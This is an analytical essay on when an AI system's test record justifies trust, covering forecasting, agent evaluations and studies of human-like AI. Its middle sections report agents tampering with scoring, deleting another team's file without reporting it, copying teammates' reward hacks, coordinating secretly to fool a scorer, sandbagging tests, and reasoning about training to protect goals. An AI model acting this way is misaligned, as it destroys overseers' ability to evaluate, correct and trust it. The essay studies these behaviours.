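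In October, Hurricane Isaias came ashore near Destin, Florida. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that conventional models at first predicted it would head towards southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's model predicted the western Florida Panhandle from the start. One storm is weak evidence, however many forecasts a model makes for it, because those forecasts depend on the same weather and tend to be right or wrong together. Two seasons of storms across three ocean basins are much stronger evidence.

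Hurricanes change from year to year, and Google has upgraded its model since its first season, so relying on an old test would be risky. But if an upgrade made the forecasts worse, forecasters would see the errors within days and could rely more on other models. Their trust is warranted in the causal sense because it would soon fall if the model became less accurate.

Metaculus' *FutureEval* scores AI models and human forecasters on questions about human affairs as the answers become known. Nobody knows the answers when the forecasts are made, so a model can't have seen them in training. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs. The professionals were ahead by 0.26 points per question. If the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that big more than nine times in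 ten.

An old record can lead people to trust a system too little as well as too much. The bots trailed by about 20 points in 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026, so anyone still relying on the 2025 result would now trust them too little.

The summer result comes from the ten best bots. A team of all 274 trailed the professionals by about 12 points, and four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot. The summer result is also based on questions that were answered within months. Nobody has yet scored these bots' predictions about 2050, and a good record on short-term questions is only weak evidence that they could predict that far ahead.

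### Whose record is it?

It is risky to trust a new AI model because its maker's other models, or AI in general, have done well. In hurricane forecasting, for example, *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) describes comparisons by the company HurriLab in which other AI models did not all match DeepMind's. A forecaster would therefore be wrong to trust any AI hurricane model just because DeepMind's has succeeded.

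The differences are larger in tests of AI agents. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a measure of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Each model faces 25 scenarios, with five attempts at each variant (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Cheating includes tampering with the scoring and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one case, an agent assigned to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it.

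| Model | Maker | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |

Cheating rates among Google's models alone range from 8.0% to 62.8%. If the hospital's agent ran on Gemini 4 Neon and someone switched it to Gemini 3.8 Flash to save money, the agent's past good behaviour would be no reason to trust it afterwards. Knowing who made a model helps somewhat, since OpenAI and Anthropic made all seven of the models that cheated least. But Anthropic's Opus 5 cheated more than three times as often as its Opus 5.5.

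The averages can also hide where a model cheats. A score of about 4% could come from a model that cheats occasionally in every scenario, or from one that always cheats in one scenario out of 25 and never in the rest. The difference matters to a hospital whose work resembles that one scenario. The averages are also imprecise because there are so few scenarios. Gray Swan's range for Opus 5.5, for example, is 1.2% to 7.8%.

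A model's track record may not hold when it gets new teammates. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models in which agents could see their teammates' work. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it. Of those that saw a cheat the system had accepted, 94% cheated themselves. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled "rejected", so rejecting it offered little protection.

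The effect lasted into new work. Among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again when they moved to a different problem with no teammates' work to look at, compared with 32% of the other agents. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of the agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, but only 2% of the others did. The rule of three fails badly here because it assumes independent trials, and one agent's cheating changes the chance that the next will cheat. So 3,000 clean runs by agents working alone would be very weak evidence of how a team would behave.

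Testers can't always be sure that agents are working alone. Faisal recalls a July 2026 cybersecurity test in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board while looking for ways to fool the scorer.

### Systems that may notice a test

All of this assumes that testing doesn't change the system's behaviour. That is true of a thermometer and probably true of the lung program. The pneumonia networks could distinguish one hospital from another, so a network might be able to distinguish test scans from real ones, but ordinary training doesn't reward it for answering them differently.

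Agents built on language models are harder to judge, because a poor test score can be as misleading as a good one. In 2025, Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* found that GPT-5 sometimes did worse on tests on purpose, to prevent its developers from removing an ability it needed for a long-term goal.

Noticing a test can also make a model look less safe. OpenAI describes *metagaming*, in which a model reasons about the test or the training process instead of just doing the task. A model may correctly work out that someone is testing its safety but wrongly conclude that it will be rewarded for following every instruction, even a dangerous one. In some cases the reasoning was so elaborate that OpenAI's researchers couldn't tell whether the model believed it was in a test.

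We can estimate how much a model's awareness of being tested weakens its record. Suppose an agent recognises 99% of tests and behaves perfectly whenever it does. Out of 3,000 clean tests, only 30 show how it behaves when it thinks the situation is real. The rule of three then gives an upper limit on its failure rate of 3/30, or 10%, instead of 0.1%. The testers have no more useful evidence than the surgeon with 30 operations, but they don't know this because they can't tell which 30 tests count.

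Awareness of *training* could be worse, since it might affect what the model becomes. Højmark and Newman (2026), two researchers at Apollo, came across an example while reading transcripts of GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* reports that the model sometimes reasoned that if it misbehaved now, training might reinforce the behaviour and make it more likely later. The model took this into account when deciding what to do. Nobody had tried to produce such reasoning, and the tasks didn't mention training.

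In Højmark and Newman's examples, the model seemed to be protecting goals it thought its developers wanted. But a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to scheme, behaving well in training so that training doesn't change those goals. Højmark and Newman suspect this reasoning grew out of metagaming during training. They want researchers to look for it throughout training, because a test of the finished model might come too late.

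The problem would remain even if a model had good intentions. An honest model that thinks a training exercise rewards a wrong answer might give that answer, reasoning that training would otherwise punish its honesty and make it less honest in future. Its developers would then see an answer the model didn't believe.

The GLM-5.3 transcripts don't show how common such reasoning is. A model's written reasoning may also omit or misdescribe what produced its answer. Still, if a model takes account of its own training when deciding how to act, its good behaviour during training is weaker evidence of how it will behave afterwards.

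### Would a more human-like system help?

People also behave better when someone is watching. Drivers slow down for speed cameras, and restaurants clean their kitchens before an announced inspection. A detector that can't recognize an inspection won't change its behavior for one, so in this respect its test results are more trustworthy than a human employee's. If an AI system became more like us in this way, its test results would be less trustworthy.

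We can trust people after an inspection because we know roughly how much their behaviour slips when the inspector leaves. We have learned this from unannounced visits, from former employees and from being unobserved ourselves. A defender of similarity could say that a human-like agent would let us reuse this knowledge. That seems right, but only if the agent resembles us in how much its behaviour changes when nobody is looking. Talking like a conscientious person wouldn't be enough, since dishonest people can do that too.

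Testers can also do things with AI that they can't do with people. They can restart a model from exactly the same point, change one detail that might give away the test, and see whether its behaviour changes. They can repeat this a thousand times without the model remembering any of it, whereas a person who has been through a surprise inspection will expect another. Hospitals could also monitor an agent permanently. An agent that behaves well whenever it thinks someone may be watching would then keep behaving well until it found a gap in the monitoring.

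### What a record needs to replace similarity

A user who knows nothing about how a system thinks can still rely on its record if the following are true:

1. The test cases are a random sample from the conditions of use, and there are enough of them. Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials with no failures, or about 4,700 with one.
2. Someone finds out the right answer in every sampled case, including cases in which the system reported nothing.
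3. The record belongs to the version in use, working with the same sort of people and other AI systems.
4. Scoring continues, and someone can withdraw the system before a decline does much harm.
5. The system can't tell tests from real use, or has no reason to behave differently in them.

DeepMind's hurricane model comes close to meeting all five. The lung program could meet them if hospitals followed up a random sample of the patients it had passed as clear, and retested the program after each update. When a hospital buys a new type of scanner, though, the doctor has no record of how the program performs on it until enough results come in. Until then, a radiologist's opinion should count for more, because we have seen radiologists adapt to new scanners before.

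The hospital's agent is much further from meeting the conditions. Its worst failures would depend on rare opportunities to do irreversible harm. Testers would have to stage about 30,000 such opportunities, and the agent would have to turn down every one, to show with 95% confidence that it would take fewer than 1 in 10,000. Each would also have to be realistic enough that the agent didn't recognise it as a test.

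## Whether likeness to humans makes AI more reliable or only easier to predict

A new scanner might leave the doctor without a track record for the lung program. A defender of similarity would say the doctor could still be fairly confident in the program if it analyzed scans the way radiologists do. This likeness might lead it to make fewer mistakes on the new scans, or to make just as many but where the doctor would expect them. Researchers have looked for both effects, mostly in tasks much simpler than reading scans.

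### Agreement about what resembles what

In *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) used more than 425,000 judgements from 1,200 people to measure how closely 491 image-recognition networks agreed with people about which things are alike. One of their measures uses questions such as whether a wolf is more like a dog or a fish. They worked out each network's answer from its *representations*, the lists of numbers it uses to stand for images. A network's *representational alignment* is the share of questions on which it agrees with people.

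Their theory predicts that both very high and very low alignment should help a network learn from a few examples. Suppose Alice teaches Bob about an animal he has never seen by telling him which familiar animals it resembles. If Bob would disagree with her about a share ε of such comparisons, each one gives him

1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

bits of useful information. If they never disagree, he gets one full bit. If they disagree 10% of the time, he gets 0.53 bits and needs nearly twice as many comparisons. If they disagree half the time, he learns nothing. But if they disagree 90% of the time, he gets 0.53 bits again, because he can reverse whatever Alice tells him.

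The networks showed this U-shaped pattern both when they learned from few examples and when they were tested on unfamiliar kinds of image. The table gives the average share of images that each of three groups of five networks classified correctly. The ImageNet-A photographs are the ones chosen because they provoke radical errors.

| Images | Most aligned | Nearest the average | Least aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
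| ImageNet-A | 59.9% | 10.3% | 30.9% |
| Paintings, toys and other renditions | 61.6% | 39.2% | 51.3% |
| Black-and-white sketches | 48.1% | 26.9% | 38.1% |

The theory may not be the right explanation for this pattern, because its worst pupil agrees with the teacher half the time, whereas the worst networks in the experiment were the ones closest to the average of all 491.

The table also makes the effect look stronger than it is, because it shows only 15 networks. Sucholutsky and Griffiths checked all 491 and corrected for how well each network did on ordinary photographs. They then found a correlation of only 0.15 to 0.24 between accuracy on these harder images and a network's distance, in either direction, from average alignment.

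They conclude that alignment is often sufficient for these benefits but not necessary. The correlations are weak, so "often sufficient" seems overstated. "Not necessary" is better supported, because one family of networks, BEiT, had very low alignment but learned well from few examples.

Alignment with humans on photographs of objects was a weaker predictor of how well networks learned to sort pictures of clothes, and weaker still for handwritten digits. So a similarity score, like a track record, may not carry over to new conditions.

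### Training networks on human judgements

A better test is to make networks more human-like and see what else changes. In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) used 4.7 million answers from people asked to pick the odd one out of three pictures. They adjusted one network, the "teacher", until it usually gave the same answers. They then used the teacher to label a much larger set of images with the answers people would probably have given, and trained other networks on those labels.

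Agreement with people rose most for comparisons between very different kinds of things. Before the training, the networks picked the same odd one out as most people in 36% to 57% of cases, where guessing would give 33%. Afterwards they did so in 66% to 69%. That is higher than the 62% agreement among people. This is possible because the researchers compared the networks with the majority's choice, and individuals often choose differently.

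The networks also got better at tasks that didn't involve judging similarity. With only one labelled example of each category to learn from, they improved in 32 of 40 comparisons. They also improved on four tests of distribution shift, in which the test images came from different subgroups than the training images, as when a network trained on some dog breeds is tested on others. On ImageNet-A, their accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points.

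This is good evidence that likeness can make a system more reliable in new conditions, because the researchers changed the likeness themselves. The change in one network also suggests why likeness helped. Before the training, the network placed lizards close to plants and fruits of a similar colour or texture. Afterwards it placed them close to other animals. People group lizards with animals because lizards are animals, so the network had learned a fact about the world that it could also have learned from a zoology textbook.

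If that is the reason, likeness will help only where people group things well. Sucholutsky and Griffiths mention protein folding as a problem where they don't, and where a system should match the laws of physics instead. Muttenthaler and colleagues warn that human judgement is full of flaws, so perfect agreement with it may not be desirable. Training the lung program to group scans as radiologists do might stop it from relying on the make of the scanner, but it might also make the program miss any cancers that only it can now detect.

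Both studies examine how networks arrange images and whether people would arrange them the same way. Neither compares the steps people and networks use to recognise an object. The studies support training a network on human judgements, which falls far short of building one that thinks as we do.

Muttenthaler and colleagues' training also made the networks easier to predict. Before this training, a network's uncertainty about the broadest comparisons correlated weakly or not at all with how long people took to answer them (about 0 to 0.18). Afterward, the correlations were about 0.5, so someone who found a comparison difficult had some reason to expect that the network would be uncertain about it.

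### A better model that does worse in use

Predictability matters because people choose what to use an AI system for. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people make that choice after seeing a few of a model's answers. They use the term *human generalisation function* for the link between what people have seen a model do and what they expect it to do next.

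They imagine two models that answer every arithmetic question correctly. The older model can do nothing else. The newer one can also do multivariable calculus, but not the single-variable calculus that students learn first. In a set of 300 questions, with 100 of each kind, users soon see that the older model is good only for arithmetic, so they ask it only those 100 questions and it gets them all right. But because the newer model can do multivariable calculus, they assume it can also do the easier kind, so they ask it all 300 questions and it gets a third of them wrong.

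The newer model is at least as good on every question, but its users get a wrong answer one time in three. They also get 100 more right answers than before, so they are worse off only if a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good.

Vafa and colleagues studied how people generalise. They asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then showed them how it had answered a different question and asked for a new estimate. They collected 18,972 examples across 79 tasks, from academic subjects to logic puzzles. Most randomly chosen pairs of questions changed nobody's estimate, so the researchers used a program to pick pairs that probably would. Wrong answers changed people's estimates more often than right ones.

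Some of the resulting expectations were mistaken. For example, people who saw a model solve an economics problem became more confident that it could do basic arithmetic. Llama-2 70B, a model from Meta, solved the economics problem but got the arithmetic wrong.

Vafa and colleagues then scored eight models on how well people's expectations fitted them. If *b* is a person's confidence that the model will be right, and *y* is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, the score for one question is

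*yb* + α(1 − *y*)(1 − *b*)

People earn credit for being confident when the model is right and doubtful when it is wrong. The weight given to wrong answers, relative to right ones, is α. When α is 1, the score suits someone who will use the model if they think it more than 50% likely to be right. When α is 99, that threshold rises to 99%. The researchers rescaled the totals to lie between 0 and 1.

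| Model | 50% threshold | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| Alpaca 7B | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |

GPT-4, the most capable of the eight models, scored best at the 50% threshold and worst at 99%, while Alpaca, a small and much weaker model, did the reverse. People were too confident in GPT-4 on the questions it got wrong, and the score at the 99% threshold depends almost entirely on those errors.

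The reversal is small, since all eight models scored between 0.379 and 0.392 at that threshold. The researchers also estimated the confidence figures with a language model they had trained on the survey, rather than by observing people use GPT-4. The argument about calculus doesn't depend on these numbers, but any estimate of how much the problem matters in practice does.

### Do newer models find the same things hard?

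All eight models are long out of date. More recent research has mostly addressed a simpler question, whether models still do worse on what people find difficult. If they do, users can rely on their own sense of difficulty to guess where a model will fail.

People can often predict which tasks a model will find difficult, up to a point. *RIDE* (2025) found a correlation of about −0.52 between how hard people rated maths problems and how often models solved them. *SciPredict* (2026), which had models predict the results of scientific experiments, found that people's difficulty ratings predicted a model's accuracy better than the model's own ratings did. But *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), which combined results on how well models mark short written answers, found no reliable link between the answers human markers disagreed about and those models marked badly. One likely reason is that children's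 unusual spelling causes more trouble for models than for teachers.

The link also seems to weaken as models improve. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) gave everyday reasoning problems to 142 people and 46 language models. People were right 71% of the time, and the models broadly had trouble with the same kinds of problem. Two of the strongest models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2, were right 90% and 87% of the time, but their answers matched people's less well. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) found that when a model reasoned for longer about maths problems, the ones it found hard had less in common with the ones people found hard.

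*The Shared Word* (2026) tested models on Dutch word puzzles that three people had also tried. The models were generally more accurate on puzzles that more of the three had solved. But GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's 2026 models, solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles that all three had missed. The researchers went through these puzzles by hand and could not find a single reason for its success.

As AI models overtake us, the tasks that are hard for them seem to overlap less with the tasks that are hard for us. A stronger model fails less often, which may matter more to users than being able to predict where it will fail. But someone who needs to avoid the remaining failures will get less help from asking whether they would find a task hard themselves.

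### Expecting AI to struggle where we do

People can expect AI to struggle with the same problems as humans even when it doesn't. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, gave 414 school maths problems to people and to an early version of ChatGPT. The people got 67% right on average and ChatGPT got 82%, but how hard a problem was for people had no bearing on whether ChatGPT could solve it. Other participants, asked to predict ChatGPT's performance, still expected it to do worse on problems that people find hard. Their expectations fell with difficulty about half as steeply as when they predicted another person's performance.

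A further experiment showed how this habit can reduce the number of problems solved. Participants repeatedly chose between a person and an AI to solve two colour-coded kinds of problem. People solved 78% of the easy kind and 23% of the hard kind, while the AI solved 66% of both. The best plan is to give the easy problems to people and the hard ones to the AI. With equal numbers of each, this solves 72% of the problems, compared with 66% if the AI gets them all and about 51% if people do.

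In an experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux, participants made 60 choices and learned the result of each before settling on a final plan. For some, the AI had a name and typed out its answers as a person might. In this group, 55% chose the best plan and 34% gave everything to the AI. The researchers described the same AI to the others as a "black box". In that group, 73% chose the best plan and 15% gave everything to the AI. A human-like *appearance* made the AI harder to predict because it encouraged people to expect human-like performance.

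They also studied Dewey, a real chatbot that answers parents' questions and sometimes misunderstands them. Asked which brand of car seat to buy, for example, a chatbot might explain where in the car to install one, or recommend a brand of baby food. Both answers are useless, but a person is much more likely to make the first mistake. Parents who saw the less reasonable kind of mistake lost more trust in the chatbot. Of these parents, 39% asked for a link to it, compared with 49% of those who saw the more reasonable kind.

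Dreyfuss and Raux regard this as an overreaction, since most of Dewey's answers were very useful. They seem right about its overall accuracy. But a strange error can still be a sign of problems in other cases, and the experiment didn't test whether Dewey's odder misunderstandings were accompanied by other faults.

People also tend to expect AI to choose as humans do. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) asked people to predict what GPT-4o would choose on a user's behalf. On average, their predictions were closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose.

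### When easy mistakes made little difference

If people dislike AI that fails in unfamiliar ways, mistakes on easy tasks should put them off more than mistakes on hard ones. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 577 American adults. Each watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and fail at one, three or five of them. Some participants saw it fail on the simplest diagrams, and others on the most complex. Participants then said how much they would pay to use the tool on a new diagram, knowing they would earn 50 cents if it succeeded.

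People who had seen the tool fail once offered 27 cents on average, those who had seen three failures offered 24, and those who had seen five offered 21. The difficulty of the diagrams it failed on made much less difference. People who had seen it fail at easy diagrams offered 23 cents, and those who had seen it fail at hard ones offered 25, a gap that could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.161).

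Strange failures still had some effect on people. According to a questionnaire, failures on easy diagrams lowered their expectations of AI slightly more than failures on hard ones did. Among people who rarely read or watch anything about AI, those who had seen five easy failures also offered significantly less than those who had seen five hard ones. People who follow AI more closely may already expect it to fail at simple things.

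Anthis and colleagues suggest that reliance is affected separately by whether a tool's abilities match what users expected and by how clearly users can see those abilities. A tool can be clear without being human-like. A calculator is far better than we are at arithmetic and can't hold a conversation, but people can easily predict what it will do. In their experiment, a tool that failed at exactly the simplest diagrams may have been nearly as easy to understand as one that failed at the most complex. They expect that errors with no obvious pattern would reduce reliance more, but have not yet tested this.

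### The value of making different mistakes

Predictability is not the only thing a user wants from a second opinion. Suppose two reviewers check the same scans, each is wrong 10% of the time, and each can only answer "cancer" or "no cancer". How often both are wrong depends on ρ, the correlation between their errors:

P(both wrong) = 0.1² + ρ × 0.1 × 0.9

| Correlation between errors | Both wrong | They disagree | An agreed answer is right |
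|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1% | 18% | 98.8% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 9% | 94.0% |
| 1 (always fail together) | 10% | 0% | 90% |

A second reviewer who is wrong whenever the first is wrong adds nothing. A less accurate reviewer can be more useful if its errors are independent of the first reviewer's. Suppose a doctor is wrong in 10% of cases. If a program is wrong in 20% of cases, independently of the doctor, both will be wrong in 2% of cases. If the second reviewer is instead another doctor, who is also wrong in 10% of cases but tends to make the same mistakes as the first, both could be wrong in 5.5%.

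People and AI systems seem to make different mistakes in some tasks. Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates describe earlier research on face recognition in which people made errors because of poor lighting or awkward angles, while programs were more likely to take two different people for the same person. Making a program more human-like could remove the advantage of combining the two. Anthis and colleagues give the example of a person and an AI with the same factual knowledge, who might do no better together on a quiz than either would alone.

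The benefit depends on what happens when the reviewers disagree, which they do in 18% of cases if their errors are independent. If a biopsy or a third reader settles every disagreement correctly, only the 1% of shared errors remain. If the doctor always overrules the program, the error rate stays at 10%. Ferrario and colleagues call it *complementarity* when a team does better than either the person or the AI alone, and note that researchers have found it hard to achieve. Dreyfuss and Raux cite a study in which good AI predictions did not make radiologists more accurate, because the radiologists gave them the wrong weight.

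A hospital that uses several AI systems may not be getting independent opinions. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) found that when advanced language models estimated how hard students would find exam questions, their estimates tended to agree with one another but not with the students' results. The study concerned judgements of difficulty, so it doesn't show that the models would misread the same scans. But someone should measure how often two systems fail on the same cases before counting them as two opinions.

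The doctor's ideal partner would therefore make different mistakes from the doctor's own, in places the doctor knew about. Likeness can't supply both.

### Could users learn a system's weaknesses instead?

If users could learn where an unfamiliar system fails, as a handler learns a dog's habits, the system could be predictable while remaining unlike humans. Some evidence is encouraging. Simply calling an AI a black box, without any training, raised the share of people who used it well by 18 percentage points. *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI* (Caplin, Deming and colleagues, 2024) found in an experiment that the benefits of AI help depend on both people's ability and how well calibrated their beliefs are. Training might improve that calibration.

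But 27% of the black-box group still chose a worse plan after 60 rounds of feedback, although there were only two kinds of problem and each had its own colour. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI that is good at one thing to be good at others, and keep expecting this after seeing contrary evidence. Telling people they are dealing with a machine may not be enough either. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) include education among the remedies for treating AI as human, but think fluent language can give the impression of a human-like mind even to people who know better.

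Users also can't learn to predict a model's errors, even with practice, if those errors depend on differences that mean nothing to them. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes models that answer one question correctly and then give a confident wrong answer to another that looks almost the same. Small changes in wording or formatting can cause this.

Software may be able to detect patterns of failure that users can't. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* used a model's internal activity to estimate, before the model answered, how likely it was to succeed. The estimates were far from perfect, with correlations of 0.40 to 0.64, but users would not need to understand the pattern behind a warning based on them.

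Training also takes time. Ferrario and colleagues argue that if a human-AI team does better only through constant monitoring and extensive retraining, the extra work may cancel much of the benefit. The lessons can also go out of date. A teacher who learned that early ChatGPT might fail at easy maths would now be wrong to expect the same of its successors.

Training doctors to predict the lung program's answers looks practical. Its makers could give doctors a short list of known weaknesses, such as scars from tuberculosis and scans from untested machines, and revise it with each update. They could then test whether doctors had learned the list by asking them to predict the program's answers on 100 scans. A general chat assistant has too many weaknesses for such a list, and people may be unable to recognise many of them.

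In an interview with Zaino (2025), *New Research Highlights the Psychology, Policy of AI and Algorithms*, Raux suggests changing the AI instead, by having developers give extra weight in training to the mistakes that damage trust most. This could make an assistant's errors more like ours, but it could also raise trust without making errors rarer. Suppose a chatbot gives ten bad answers in every 100, five of them absurd, and training makes the absurd ones plausible. Its users would trust it more, though it would be wrong just as often. They would also catch fewer of its mistakes, because absurd answers are easier to spot, as when a parent asks about car seats and gets an answer about baby food.
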